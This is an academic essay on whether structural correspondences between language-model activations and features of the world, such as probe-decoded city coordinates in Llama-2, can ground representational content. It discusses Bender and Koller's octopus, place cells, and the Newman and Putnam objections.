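# Can structural correspondences between network states and the world ground representational content in language models?

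## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether any of the network's internal states are about the world that the text describes, or whether they concern only words and the patterns in which words occur. Structural-correspondence accounts of representation, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, bear directly on this dispute. According to these accounts, a set of internal states can represent a set of things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things.

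This kind of mirroring occurs in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama-2 models. They recorded the activity each name produced and fitted a linear formula to convert it into a latitude and longitude. The formula worked well on places not used in the fitting. Although Llama-2 learned from text alone, its activity for the words "Los Angeles" contains enough information to locate the city approximately.

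The title of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper implies that Llama-2 represents Los Angeles, but they also point out that a successful readout does not imply that the model uses that information, and they look for evidence of use separately. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that cites the same result, gives a stronger caution. It argues that a mapping between internal states and some external state of affairs does not show that the model represents that state of affairs, because models with different architectures can share a similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

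Part of the difficulty is that "representation" has more than one sense. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that machine-learning practitioners often call any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with a feature of the input. The coordinate result is enough to establish representation in this loose sense. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more, and the dispute is about their more demanding sense.

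### Inside a language model

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. In the transformer, the dominant design, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can add information about the class to the vector for "it".

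The numbers that a layer produces for a token form an activation vector. A layer with *n* units produces *n* numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. In the Llama-2 models, *n* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. Distance, direction and betweenness are well defined even with this many dimensions, so we can ask whether the point for Boston is closer to the point for New York than to the point for Tokyo.

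Training changes the network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the network computes P(next token | preceding tokens), a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. Some philosophers think that this feedback affects what a model's states can be about. Gurnee and Tegmark used base models, so human feedback played no part in producing their map.

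A model is text-bound if its inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Many current systems also take in images or operate tools, but the text-bound case is more instructive because, if a network with no senses or body can have states about cities, then representational content does not require perception or action. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that content requires neither, and that adding a camera would not be sufficient for content.

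The linear formula in the coordinate experiment is an example of a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. For a place name with activation vector **a**, the probe's estimate is **a**W, where W is a table of weights with one row for each unit and one column each for latitude and longitude. The fitting procedure picks the W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

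over the training places. Here A stacks up their activation vectors, Y holds their true coordinates, and the second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed by memorising. The researchers leave the language model itself as it was and learn only W. They also supply Y, so the coordinate system of latitude and longitude comes from them and need not be one in which the model does anything.

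An older technique, the static embedding, gives each word a single fixed vector learned from co-occurrence statistics, which record how often words appear near one another. The word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, whereas a language model's activation vectors change with the context and from layer to layer. Static embeddings are useful for comparison because it is fairly clear that they are learned only from co-occurrence statistics.

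### Vehicle, content and error

The printed lines on a road map represent roads. Philosophers call the physical carrier of a representation the vehicle and what it represents the content. Susan Hurley drew this distinction for the philosophy of mind in 1998, and *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) is one recent attempt to apply it to activations. In a language model, the candidate vehicles are activation vectors and the relations among them. Everything an engineer can measure directly is a property of the vehicle, including which units are active, how far apart two points lie, and what happens downstream if someone changes a value. What the vehicle is about is a further question, and for the state that "Los Angeles" produces there are at least two possible answers. The state may be about a city in California, or it may be about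 the words "Los Angeles" and the other words that tend to surround them. Content of the first kind is world-involving, and the dispute is over whether text-only models have any.

Anything that has content can get things wrong. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges in the visual scene, but in the illusion known as Kanizsa's triangle, some of them respond where there is no edge. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as misrepresentation, and they hold that any representation must be capable of it. Misrepresentation is surprisingly hard to explain. Millière and Buckner use the standard example of a state in a frog's brain that flies normally cause and bees occasionally cause. If a state represented whatever causes it, this one would represent flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be mistaken. Most theorists therefore appeal to function. On their view, the state's function is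 to respond to flies, because evolution or learning selected it for that, so a response to a bee is an error.

The same test applies to the map in Llama-2. Suppose the probe places a town three hundred miles from its true location. If the activation vector represents the town's location, we can ask whether the model is wrong about where the town is, whereas if the vector merely correlates with location, only the probe can be mistaken. The probe's accuracy can't show which view is correct, because on either view we would expect high accuracy with some errors.

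Grounding here means whatever gives a vehicle its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word, including the link between a word and sensory images, the link between a word and other words, and the common ground that two speakers build up in conversation. They argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, solves the problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Links to images or to a database leave the learner in much the same position, because the images and database entries need content of their own. Grounded content must also be independent of interpreters. If ants happened to trace a word in the sand, its meaning would come from the person who read it.

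### Words, understanding and consciousness

The debate about the words that models produce is easy to confuse with the debate about their internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student named Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have only made a pattern, but Luke has made a false claim about Peano (Gödel proved incompleteness), so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though that sentence is all he has ever read about him. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the difference is historical, because Luke's use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano himself. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read may inherit the same chain. They don't claim to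 have proved that it does, only that a lack of contact with Peano is no objection, since Luke has had none either.

This argument does not concern activation vectors. If it succeeds, the "Los Angeles" in a model's output refers to Los Angeles whether or not the model contains anything like a map, just as most English speakers can refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart. The coordinate result bears on a different question, whether the internal states that produce the words have content, which the history of the words does not settle. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if the internal states have content, the outputs derive meaning from them, so the two questions may be connected.

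Understanding and consciousness are also separate questions from representation. The edge-detecting neurons represent edges on most theories of content, but nobody supposes that they understand what an edge is or have experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language, know anything or have minds. Finding that a vector represents a city would not imply any of the three.

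### The octopus

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) makes the best-known case against world-involving content in models trained only on text. NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a digital text. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke. These intents are about something outside language. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no signal from which to learn the pairing, however much text it is trained on.

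In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats a phrase that B used in reply to similar-looking messages, and A makes sense of the reply herself. When a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks, she begs for advice and the octopus fails to help. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model of the time, which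 answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

That last stage has not held up well, since current models often reply plausibly to questions about coconut catapults, as Coelho Mollo and Millière remark. They retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The retelling is a better test because the argument no longer depends on a forecast about performance. Even if the octopus answers everything well, we can still ask whether its states are about coconuts or only about signals that tend to follow other signals.

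Bender and Koller asked mainly about linguistic meaning, but the philosopher Iwan Williams sees an analogous challenge for internal states. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) calls it the text-boundedness challenge. If a system only ever takes in and produces text, it is hard to see how its states could be about anything else. He notes that the argument is strongest if causal or informational links are the only source of content. On the simplest theory of that type, a state R represents X because instances of X reliably cause R, much as smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it. Edges cause activity in the visual cortex, but coconuts never cause activity in a text-bound model, which receives only the word for them.

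The link might run through the word "coconut", since coconuts affect when people write it. Williams doubts that this will help much, because people so often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it, thanks to a chain of testimony that a language model could also join. The uranium case shows that direct contact is unnecessary, but it is less clear that an indirect link is enough. A person who first hears of uranium already has many contentful states to connect it with, and whether the model has any is the point at issue. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think the link is easy to establish, because such links are abundant. Their case depends mainly on whether training gave the model's states the function of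 carrying information about the world.

Theirs is one of several routes to content that do without direct contact:

- **Causal-historical reference**, the route that Mandelkern and Linzen take, lets words inherit their referents from the community that uses them.
- **Conceptual role semantics** locates meaning in the inferences that connect a concept to other concepts, which a system might pick up from text.
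- **Information plus function** ties content to what a state has been selected to carry information about, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in allowing learning from feedback, as well as evolution, to do the selecting.

Structural accounts seem to offer a more direct reply to the octopus argument, because two patterns of relations can match even if no signal has ever passed between them. Suppose that A and B often telegraph each other about their walks, and that the octopus's states for "spring", "hut" and "beach" settle into an arrangement that mirrors the layout of the island. The octopus has still never met a beach, but it now has something that looks much like a map of the island. Bender and Koller grant that whatever the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents and the meanings of their words, and that neural networks capture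 similarities of meaning, but they deny that such a reflection amounts to meaning. A structural theorist can reply that, under the right conditions, such a reflection is part of what it is for the octopus's states to be about the island.

Anders Søgaard has answered Bender and Koller along these lines. Williams objects that hardly any structural theorist thinks a match is sufficient by itself. They usually also require that the system exploit the match to succeed at some task. The octopus's only task is to send signals down a cable, and it may be able to do that well without its states having anything to do with the island.

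## How a matching structure could make one thing represent another

A road map and a country are made of different materials, but the distances between the dots on the map are proportional to the distances between the towns. Structural theorists propose that the octopus's states could match the island in a similar way, and that activation vectors could match cities. Some kinds of match are much stricter than others, so to assess the proposal we need to know what counts as a match. We also need to know how a representation based on matching could be wrong.

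### Correspondence as a mapping

Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of things with a relation S among them. A structural correspondence is a function *f* that assigns a thing to each vehicle in such a way that, for any vehicles *a* and *b*,

R(*a*, *b*) if and only if S(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

Artiga adopts essentially this definition in *Understanding Structural Representations*, following Shea. On a map of Europe, for example, the vehicles are dots, and *f* takes each dot to a city. R could be "is to the right of" and S could be "is east of". The dot for Berlin is to the right of the dot for Paris, just as Berlin is east of Paris.

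A homomorphism requires only that whenever R holds between two vehicles, S holds between the corresponding things. For example, if a map marks only the main ferry routes, every line between two ports corresponds to a ferry, but there may also be ferries between ports with no line between them. An isomorphism also requires that vehicles and things pair one to one, with none left over on either side, and that R holds whenever S does. To meet this standard, the ferry map would need exactly one dot for every port and a line for every route.

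Both of these are all-or-nothing, so a single misprinted line breaks an isomorphism. Researchers who compare activations with the world therefore use graded measures, such as the share of pairs for which the relation carries over, or the correlation between distances among activations and distances in the world. Philosophers have relaxed the requirement too. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, require only that physical relations among the vehicles preserve some aspects of how the represented things are organised. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, quote that definition and add that the match need only be as close as the task requires. For example, a hiker can use a map that is too inaccurate for a surveyor.

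The modern account is about relations, whereas the old idea was that a representation looks like its object. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls the sharing of properties first-order resemblance. A painting of a red ball may itself be red, but as the philosopher Robert Cummins pointed out in 1989, nobody expects to find something red and spherical in the brain of a person who thinks about the ball. In second-order resemblance, the relations among the vehicles mirror the relations among the things they stand for. The vehicles need not share any property with those things, so the fact that activation vectors have no latitude is no objection to the map in Llama-2. The mirrored relations also need not be spatial. Williams mentions research in cognitive science on internal structures that mirror social and causal relations.

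Theorists disagree about whether the relation among the vehicles must itself represent something. Heemskerk and Piccinini contrast two definitions in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*. In 1990, the psychologist Randy Gallistel required only that entities, relations and operations on one side map onto those on the other. Shea requires that the relation among the vehicles represent the relation among the things. Contour lines on a hiking map meet Shea's condition because the closeness of the lines represents the steepness of the ground. Closeness then can't also represent something else, such as the type of soil.

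Philosophers also disagree about how much the account covers. Shea doubts that sentences are structural representations. Even if they are, he argues, they are far more general than maps, because combining a subject with a predicate barely limits what can be expressed. Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that a sentence such as "Alice loves Bob" is a structural representation, since the arrangement of the words maps onto the arrangement of lover and beloved, and that sentences and maps differ in generality only by degree. The geometry of activation space is a better candidate for map-like representation, provided that closeness or direction in that space has a definite function.

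### Four towns on a road

Suppose four towns lie along a straight road, and a system has one unit whose activation takes a different value for each town. The four values are the vehicles, and *f* maps each value to the town in its row.

| Town | Position | Activation | Activation after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 0 km | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Barton | 10 km | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Corley | 20 km | 0.5 | 0.3 |
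| Denby | 30 km | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Let R be "is a higher activation than" and S be "is further along the road than". In the original column, R and S agree for all six pairs of towns, so the activations are isomorphic to the towns with respect to order.

The activations do not preserve spacing. Neighbouring towns are always 10 km apart, but the gaps between neighbouring activations are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Denby would need a value of 0.7 for the spacing to be even. Instead, the step from Corley to Denby is 0.4, the same as the step from Ashby to Corley, although Ashby and Corley are twice as far apart as Corley and Denby. The same four numbers therefore match the road in one respect but not in another, so we can't say whether "the structure" matches until we name a relation.

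A graded measure such as correlation can obscure the difference between preserving order and preserving distance. The six pairwise distances between the towns' activations have a correlation of about 0.91 with the six road distances. A linear probe fitted to all four towns places them at roughly 2, 9, 17 and 32 km, and the activations have a correlation of 0.98 with the true positions. Someone who saw only the 0.98 might conclude that the unit encodes distance, although it preserves only the towns' order exactly.

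In the last column, the values for Barton and Corley are exchanged. If higher activation stands for being further along the road, the system now represents Barton as beyond Corley, which is false. A driver who relied on it to find the first town after Ashby would go to Corley, 10 km too far. The other five pairs of towns are still in the right order. Exchanging Ashby and Denby instead would have been worse, because it reverses five of the six pairs.

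This account of misrepresentation assumes that *f* stays the same after the swap, so that the value the system produces for Barton still counts as Barton's. If we let *f* change, we can assign 0.3 to Barton and 0.5 to Corley again, and the match is perfect. Any four different activations can be matched to the order of any four towns in this way, which is also the basis for the objection that matches are too easy to find. A structure can therefore misrepresent only if something other than the quality of the match determines which vehicle represents which thing.

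In the experiment on Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark paired the vector for each name with the place that people use the name for. This pairing is natural, but the experimenters chose it. A theory of content has to explain what about the model or its history would favour the same pairing.

### From Shepard to O'Brien and Opie

The comparison between thoughts and maps is older than the formal account. Artiga traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who around 1930 described beliefs as maps by which we steer. The psychologist Roger Shepard gave the idea an experimental form. In 1970 he and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar US states are in shape, and their judgements followed much the same pattern whether they saw outlines or only names. Shepard and Chipman proposed a second-order isomorphism, in which the internal states for two similar shapes are more alike than those for two dissimilar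 ones. Shepard thus located resemblance in the relations among many internal states, so no single internal state has to resemble the shape it represents.

In 1978, Stephen Palmer, another psychologist, called a match of this type natural if the constraint behind it comes from the vehicles themselves and nobody has to impose it. The activations for the four towns are an example. If Corley's value is higher than Barton's and Barton's is higher than Ashby's, Corley's has to be higher than Ashby's because of how numbers are ordered. Position along a road obeys the same constraint. A list of sentences has no such built-in constraint, so someone could write that Barton is beyond Ashby, that Corley is beyond Barton and that Ashby is beyond Corley.

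The philosopher Chris Swoyer explained in 1991 why a natural match is useful. When a representation and its object share a structure, a person can reason directly about the representation and apply the conclusions to the object, which Swoyer called surrogative reasoning. We can find out whether Denby is beyond Barton by comparing 0.9 with 0.3, without examining the road. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, every acceptable theory of scientific representation must explain how such reasoning is possible, as when a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray. The reasoning goes wrong when it relies on a relation that the representation doesn't preserve. If we subtracted activations to get distances, for example, we would conclude that Corley and Denby are twice as far apart as Ashby and Barton, but the activations don't preserve relative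 distances.

Cummins dismissed first-order resemblance in 1989, but in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) he defended a claim about second-order resemblance that most of his successors would find too strong, that isomorphism is both necessary and sufficient for representation. This seems to rule out error, since a structure that failed to match a thing would not represent it. Cummins responded by distinguishing a representation's content from its target, the thing to which a system applies it on a particular occasion. On this view, the swapped activations accurately represent a road on which Corley comes before Barton. The error lies in applying them to a road where it doesn't, just as someone might use an accurate map of Oslo to find their way around Bergen. The distinction makes clear what error requires, but most of the explanation still has to come from an account of what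 fixes the target.

O'Brien and Opie replaced isomorphism with the partial match described above, and they placed the structure in physical relations among the vehicles. They distinguish this from a match that depends on causal relations among the vehicles. In a neural network, the distance between two activation vectors is a physical relation, whereas the tendency of one state to produce another is a causal relation.

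O'Brien has also answered the most famous objections to resemblance, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in *Languages of Art*. Everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as he resembles it, but he doesn't represent the portrait. Two cars from the same assembly line are very alike, but neither is a picture of the other. O'Brien accepts these points and concludes that representation involves three things: a vehicle, an object, and a user whose behaviour towards the object depends on the vehicle. The user is what makes representation run in one direction, which resemblance alone does not. Most later structuralists agree that a match grounds content only when a system uses it. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski express this by calling structural similarity a "fuel of success".

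### Correspondence without contact

For models limited to text, the account's most attractive feature is that a match can exist between things that have never interacted. O'Brien's argument for it begins with a thermostat that the philosopher Fred Dretske used to defend a causal theory. A two-metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and starts the furnace. Dretske says that the strip represents the temperature because the temperature causes the strip's state and the manufacturer installed the strip for that reason. O'Brien points out that the temperature causes changes in the strip and that the strip's curvature also mirrors the temperature in an orderly way. He then considers each relation without the other. If the curvature merely correlated with the temperature, without being caused by it, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If the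 temperature heated the strip without changing its shape, the furnace would never come on. He concludes that the correspondence, not the causal link, explains why the thermostat works.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a strip that keeps its shape has lost its means of moving the switch as well as its correspondence with temperature. A fairer comparison is with a jumbled strip, which bends by a different amount at each temperature but in no regular order, so that it curves more at 15 degrees than at either 10 or 20. The temperature still causes every bend, but the furnace now comes on at scattered temperatures, which favours O'Brien. However, an engineer could make the jumbled strip work by adding a device that looks up the temperature for each curvature in a table. The ordinary thermostat needs the structure because its switch responds to *more* and *less* curvature, but a mechanism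 that treats each state as an arbitrary code does not. For a language model, it therefore matters how later layers use the vectors.

O'Brien gives a biological example in which the causal link is missing. Certain bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which steer them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere, this takes them down into deeper water, where there is little oxygen. The magnets line up with the direction of this safe water, but the water has no effect on them. The water has still played a causal role, because evolution favoured bacteria whose magnets led them there. The example shows that a state can correspond usefully to something that doesn't act on it, but it doesn't show that the thing can be absent from the system's whole history.

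### Place cells

The standard biological example of structural representation is in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals use for navigation. In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and his colleagues found that some of its cells, now called place cells, are most active when a rat is in a particular location. A single place cell is a detector for a place, and the structure is in how the cells affect one another. According to Williams, cells whose places are adjacent tend to have strong excitatory connections, so activity in one makes activity in the other more likely. If *f* maps each cell to its place, strong connections between cells correspond to adjacency between their places.

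A rat could use this structure to plan a route before moving. Williams cites several computational models in which the network runs offline, meaning that its activity no longer follows the rat's current location. In one type of mechanism, activity begins in the cells for the goal and spreads outwards through the strong connections. Suppose two corridors lead from the rat to some food, one passing through three places and the other through six. If each step takes about the same time, the activity reaches the cells for the rat's own position sooner by the shorter corridor. The rat can then set off in the direction the activity came from, without measuring either corridor. The spread of activity replaces walking through the maze, which makes it a simple mechanical form of Swoyer's surrogative reasoning.

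Lee and Calder include this capacity for offline use among their four conditions for structural representation. The other three are the correspondence itself, guidance of action, and the possibility of the system detecting an error. If a rat's map shows an opening where there is now a wall, the rat will fail to get through, and its brain can change the connections so that the next attempt goes better. Because the match comes in degrees, the failure and the repair can too. A map with one bad connection may get a few routes wrong and leave the others intact, but it is hard to see how a single on–off detector could be slightly wrong about the layout of a maze.

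Place cells make a strong case for structure, but only in combination with causal contact. The rat has been in the maze, and each cell's response to a particular place gives us an independent reason to pair the two. The four activations lacked such a reason when we allowed *f* to vary. Once the pairing is fixed, the connections among the cells can represent the maze accurately or inaccurately. A text-only model has no cell that fires in Los Angeles, so for structure to ground content about the city, either the pairing must come from elsewhere or the structure must somehow supply it.

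### How much structure has to explain

How serious this problem is depends on how ambitious the structural theory is. Williams distinguishes strong from moderate structuralism, using terms from the philosopher Nirshberg. Strong structuralists hold that only correspondence can ground content, while moderate structuralists hold that it grounds some content and that other relations, such as correlation, can too. Neither position implies that a match is enough by itself, and Cummins is unusual in making that further claim.

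O'Brien comes close to strong structuralism about minds. He argues that a causal relation between a state and an object cannot explain how the state allows a creature to behave appropriately towards the object, whereas a resemblance can. Lee and Calder are moderates who offer their four conditions as sufficient for one type of representation and leave room for others. If strong structuralism is true, a language model whose states fail the structural test has no content at all. On a moderate view, it might still have content in the way Coelho Mollo and Millière favour, through information and function. A moderate can also say that a causal or historical link ties the vector for "Los Angeles" to the city, while structure explains how the model gets the city's distance from San Diego right or wrong. This seems more promising for a text-bound model, since a strong structuralist would have to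 explain what pairs the vector with the city using only the structural match and its use.

Structural theories are also used to answer two different questions, which Morgan (2013) separates in *Representations gone mental*. One is whether something is a representation, and the other is what it represents. Morgan imagines a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. A full account of how the kidney works would leave us wondering why anyone should call any part of it a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey calls the demand to explain why something counts as a representation the job description challenge. On his view, a state counts as one only if it is about something, can misrepresent it, and has its effects partly because of what it is about.

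A theory of what states represent can fail to meet this challenge. Ruth Millikan explains content by biological function, and holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity because its function is to prepare the body for them. Ramsey objects that preparing the body is no more a representational job than filtering blood is. His own answer relies on structure. An internal model does a recognisable job by standing in for an external system while the organism reasons about that system, as a map stands in for a town.

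Morgan doubts that this sets structural representations apart. He argues that once we spell the conditions out, every structural representation is also a detector and vice versa, and that plants contain both. If he is right, finding one in a language model would be very little evidence that the model has anything like a mind. He thinks structural representations seem special only because people confuse them with the mental models used in memory and imagination, which work when their objects are absent. Lee and Calder would not regard this as a confusion, since they include offline use in their definition.

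Structure can help answer Ramsey's challenge without settling what a state is about. Suppose later layers of Llama-2 compare the vectors for two cities, and the model's answers depend on the result. This would be good evidence that the vectors stand in for something. That could be the cities or the way people write about them, and if the two are arranged alike, the comparison could work the same way in either case.

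## Why a match of structure is too easy to find

When we let the assignment *f* vary, any four different activations matched the order of the four towns. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman proved more generally that if one set of things has a certain structure, any other set of the same size also has that structure under some relation. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's philosophy of physics, but his proof has become the standard objection to the idea that a structural match could ground content.

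### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know the structure of the external world and nothing else about it. If we hear two notes of different pitch, we may infer that two different stimuli reached our ears. We may also assume that such stimuli can be ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, but we can't know what that property is. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture.

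Newman found Russell's view attractive but thought it left us knowing almost nothing about the world. If Russell is right, we can say only that the world's parts have a certain structure with respect to *some* relation. Newman replied that this is true of any collection with the right number of members.

The proof is short. Let V be a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and let T be any set of things with the same number of members. Because the numbers are equal, we can pair vehicles with things one to one. Let *f* be any such pairing, and let *f*⁻¹ be its inverse, which takes each thing back to its vehicle. Now define a relation S among the things:

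S(*x*, *y*) if and only if R(*f*⁻¹(*x*), *f*⁻¹(*y*)).

S holds between two things if and only if R holds between their vehicles. For any vehicles *a* and *b*, S(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) therefore holds if and only if R(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*a*)), *f*⁻¹(*f*(*b*))) does. Since *f*⁻¹(*f*(*a*)) is *a*, and likewise for *b*, R(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if S(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) does, which is the definition of a structural correspondence. The proof doesn't depend on what the vehicles or the things are.

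*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) describes a music class in which parents and children sit in a circle. To carry "left-hand neighbour" over from the children to the adults, we start with an adult, find that adult's child, move to the next child on the left, and find that child's parent. Since the families sit in pairs, this takes us to the adult's own left-hand neighbour. If we had paired the children with adults at random, the same procedure would still have given us a function on the adults, though probably one without a name. All these pairings exist at once, without any change in the seating.

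The four activations 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 can be assigned to the four towns in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Three of these are below, where R means "is a higher activation than".

| Activation | Assignment A | Assignment B | Assignment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ashby | Denby | Corley |
| 0.3 | Barton | Corley | Ashby |
| 0.5 | Corley | Barton | Denby |
| 0.9 | Denby | Ashby | Barton |
| Matching relation among the towns | is further along the road than | is nearer the start of the road than | holds for six pairs of towns, with no obvious description |

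In assignment C, the matching relation holds between Ashby and Corley, between Denby and each of those two, and between Barton and each of the other three. This list of pairs may be all that can be said about the relation. The other 21 assignments also have matching relations, and all 24 relations differ because each puts the towns in a different order.

Most readers think Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, although Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text. Newman's objection is a problem for *The Analysis of Matter* whether or not Russell conceded it. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, Newman's argument implies that, on the book's view, observation can discover only how many things there are. Similarly, if we claim only that a language model's activations share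 a structure with the world's cities under some relation or other, we are claiming no more than that there are enough cities to form that structure.

### Too many representations, too many contents

Williams concludes that, because matches are so easy to find, an account that relied on matching alone would classify any structure as a representation and give each representation radically indeterminate content. A theory can solve one of these problems without solving the other.

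Four pebbles of different weights match the four towns, so on this theory they would represent the towns. We could rule this out by restricting the theory to brains and neural networks, but the activations would still match the towns in 24 ways, and they would match the seasons and the pebbles too. If we instead said that every state represents whatever caused it, the rings in a tree trunk would have a definite content, the tree's age, but almost everything would represent something. For language models, indeterminacy is the more pressing problem, because we want to know whether the vector for "Los Angeles" is about that city in particular.

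Indeterminacy arises even with ordinary spatial relations, not just contrived ones like the one in assignment C. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan remarks that "mappings are cheap" and discusses a model of how the brain guides a hand to an object. One step subtracts the hand's position from the object's position to give the movement required. Egan points out that a mariner who knows the distance and bearing from his home port to his ship and to a buried treasure could use the same subtraction to work out his course from the ship to the treasure. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the subject is hands or ships.

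Nelson Goodman objected to resemblance on the grounds that it is reflexive and symmetric, while representation is neither. The same objection applies to structural matches. Any structure matches itself, because pairing each element with itself preserves every relation. If *f* is an isomorphism from the activations to the towns, *f*⁻¹ is an isomorphism from the towns to the activations, but nobody thinks that Ashby represents the number 0.1. A homomorphism need not run both ways, but its direction depends only on which side has the extra relations. If a ferry map omits some routes, there is a homomorphism from the map onto the ferries. If the map instead showed every route and added one that doesn't exist, the homomorphism would run from the ferries to the map, although the map would still represent the ferries.

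### Putnam's permutation argument

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam used a construction much like Newman's to argue that the truth of our sentences can't fix what our words refer to. Suppose we reinterpret each town's name to refer to the next town along, so that "Ashby" refers to Barton, "Barton" to Corley, "Corley" to Denby, and "Denby" back to Ashby. We also reinterpret "is further along the road than" so that it holds between two towns exactly when the original relation held between the towns one step before them in this cycle. The sentence "Denby is further along the road than Corley" now means that the new relation holds between Ashby and Denby, which is true because the original relation holds between Denby and Corley. Every other sentence about the order of the towns also keeps its truth value. If we adjust the other predicates in the same way, so does every sentence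 in the language.

This matters for language models because they learn from sentences. If a model assigned high probability to the true sentences about the four towns and low probability to the false ones, it would be equally successful under the normal interpretation and the permuted one. Predicting text perfectly therefore wouldn't be enough to make its states about Ashby rather than Barton.

The obvious reply is that people's use of the name "Ashby" is causally connected to Ashby and not to Barton. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, "names refer to what stands in the right causal relation to their use", and that we can reinterpret "causal" along with the theory's other terms. The philosopher David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal relation itself is supposed to constrain reference, whether or not anyone has a true theory about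 it. Lewis's objection seems right, and it generalises. Whatever singles out one match from the rest has to be a fact about the system and its surroundings, not a further description of the system.

### Admitting only natural relations

Lewis proposed that, among interpretations that otherwise fit equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural referents. Some properties and relations are more natural than others in the sense that they mark real similarities between things. "Has a greater mass than" is a natural relation, but the relation in assignment C is not if its six pairs really have nothing in common. A structural theorist could borrow this idea and count a match only when it preserves a natural relation.

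Newman had already considered a version of this reply, on which only real relations count. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it holds between. He imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between *a* and each of the others but between no other pair. The relation looks fictitious, but "has a name from a different alphabet" holds for the same pairs and is real, though trivial. Newman concluded that Russell's defenders would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and that it would be absurd to count importance among the basic qualities of the world. Lewis accepts something close to the view Newman found absurd, since he treats naturalness as an objective feature of the world.

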